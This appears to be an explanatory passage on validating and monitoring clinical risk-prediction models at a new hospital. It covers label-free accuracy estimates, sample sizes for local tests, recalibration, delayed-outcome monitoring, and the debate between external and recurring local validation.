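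Models are often overconfident, so some methods use source data to correct for this when estimating error. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models into a score for each case, then sets a threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. If the source error rate is 5% and 12% of new cases score below the threshold, the estimated error in the new group is 12%.

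Disagreement between models can also reveal errors. When two models disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 20% of new patients, at least one has an error rate of 10% or more, whatever kind of shift has occurred. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates, because both models may make the same mistake.

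*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites a method called agreement-on-the-line, which measures how often models agree with each other in the source and new groups. The method uses the line relating these agreement rates to estimate the line relating the models' accuracies in the two groups, so it works only if the two lines match. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) has a similar limitation because it uses agreement among a language model's repeated answers. The paper's bound on the calibration error includes a term for how closely agreement tracks correctness, which can't be measured without labels.

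All these estimates fail under concept shift. Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients at the 21st hospital into two risk levels, and the hospital has a new treatment that saves half of the patients who would have died elsewhere.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths under the source relation | Deaths with the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 60 |
| **Correct predictions** | | 920 | 820 |

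Average confidence is 92% in both cases, but accuracy is 92% in the first and 82% in the second. The inputs and the models are the same, so the threshold method and agreement between models also give the same estimates. A low label-free estimate of accuracy is a good reason to investigate, but a test with outcomes is still needed when the estimate is high.

### How many local outcomes a check takes

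If the hospital's old records include outcomes, it can test the model on them without waiting. It must use only the inputs known on admission, because old records often contain later entries. A silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but nobody sees the scores, avoids this problem and also tests the data connection.

Suppose the hospital will not use a model with accuracy below 85%. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, testing it on about 280 patients gives an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy exceeds 85%. Training a model would take far more patients. In the worst case, a small local sample does not reduce the amount of source data needed for training.

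If 5% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate but catches no deaths, so the hospital also needs to know the model's sensitivity, the share of deaths it catches. Measuring a sensitivity near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 deaths, or about 1,230 patients at that death rate. Checking prediction sets also requires local outcomes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that when inputs and outcomes both shift, one must either measure coverage in the new group or justify it with a further assumption.

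### Recalibrating and retraining

Average risk is the easiest thing to check. If a model predicts 8% mortality but 12% of patients die, a group of 50 would have six deaths instead of the predicted four, which could easily be chance. A group of 500 would have 60 deaths instead of 40, which is more than three standard deviations above the prediction.

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. The simplest version multiplies every patient's odds of death by the same factor. Suppose the model predicts a 5% risk for 900 patients and a 35% risk for 100 patients, an average of 8%. Multiplying the odds by 1.67 raises these risks to about 8.1% and 47.3%, and the average to 12%. A second parameter can spread the risks out if they are too close together, or draw them together if they are too far apart, but estimating it requires more observed outcomes.

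Recalibration is enough when the model still ranks patients well. These corrections leave the ranking unchanged, so an AUC of 0.65 will still be 0.65 afterwards. If the ranking is poor, the staff should first look for differences in measurement or a missing input. If neither explains the problem, the model needs retraining. A hospital with few outcomes can train a small model that takes the original model's score and two or three local variables as inputs. Full retraining makes sense only if the new model beats these simpler updates on local patients whose data was not used to fit any of them.

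Every update also weakens the earlier evidence. A retrained model is a new predictor, and results from other hospitals describe the old one.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A model that passes its first test can fail later, for example after the hospital changes its laboratory or opens a new ward. If the model predicts 30-day mortality, the outcomes of patients admitted at the end of January are not all known until the beginning of March. Until then, staff can monitor missing values, the distribution of inputs and the share of patients flagged. These checks can detect a broken data feed within a day, but not a change in how the inputs relate to death.

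Recent patients can bias the results because deaths are known as they happen, but survival is certain only after 30 days. The staff will overestimate mortality if they count only patients with known outcomes, and underestimate it if they count everyone still alive as a survivor. Including only patients admitted at least 30 days ago avoids both errors.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A running total of actual minus expected deaths, with a stricter limit, is often better. Suppose the hospital admits 200 patients a month, and mortality rises from the predicted 8% to 12%. On average, the total grows by about eight deaths a month and exceeds three standard deviations in the third month. With the 30-day delay, the staff would notice after about four months.

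Using the model can also change the outcomes. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would have died without extra care, and the alerts lead doctors to save 20 of them. The records then show 20 deaths, so the alerts look half as accurate as they were. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. The hospital should keep the results from the silent trial for comparison, because doctors didn't see the alerts then. It should also record which patients received extra care because of an alert.

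### External validation or repeated local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep repeating the test. They propose this as a replacement for external validation, in which developers must show that a model works at other hospitals before anyone adopts it.

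The cases described earlier support local testing. The mammography ensemble did well in Sweden but worse in Los Angeles, and hospitals could not safely copy each other's alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis model. Local tests can also detect changes over time, which a single external study can't.

But external validation is still needed. The tests on unseen schizophrenia trials showed that some models were nearly useless, and having every hospital discover such a failure separately would be wasteful. External tests also show how much accuracy varies between hospitals, which a hospital can't learn from its own patients alone. If a hospital has data on enough outcomes, though, a recent local test should count for more than any number of results from elsewhere.

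Many hospitals have too few deaths to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. A rural hospital with 600 admissions a year and a death rate of 5% has 30 deaths a year. If the model correctly predicts 24 of them, its sensitivity could be from about 63% to 90%. Repeating the test each year would not help much, because reliably detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65% takes about 135 deaths in each of the two periods being compared, or four and a half years of admissions per period.

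Such a hospital could combine its own results with those of other hospitals by partial pooling, which relies on the external tests that Youssef and colleagues would replace. This works only if some of those hospitals resemble it. If all the external results come from large research centres, several rural hospitals may do best to run one test together, defining the outcome the same way and reporting each site's results separately. Ten hospitals of this size would have about 300 deaths a year, enough to measure the predictor's sensitivity across all ten to within about five percentage points. Each hospital would still need to check its own average risk and data feed, because the combined figure could hide a fault at one site.
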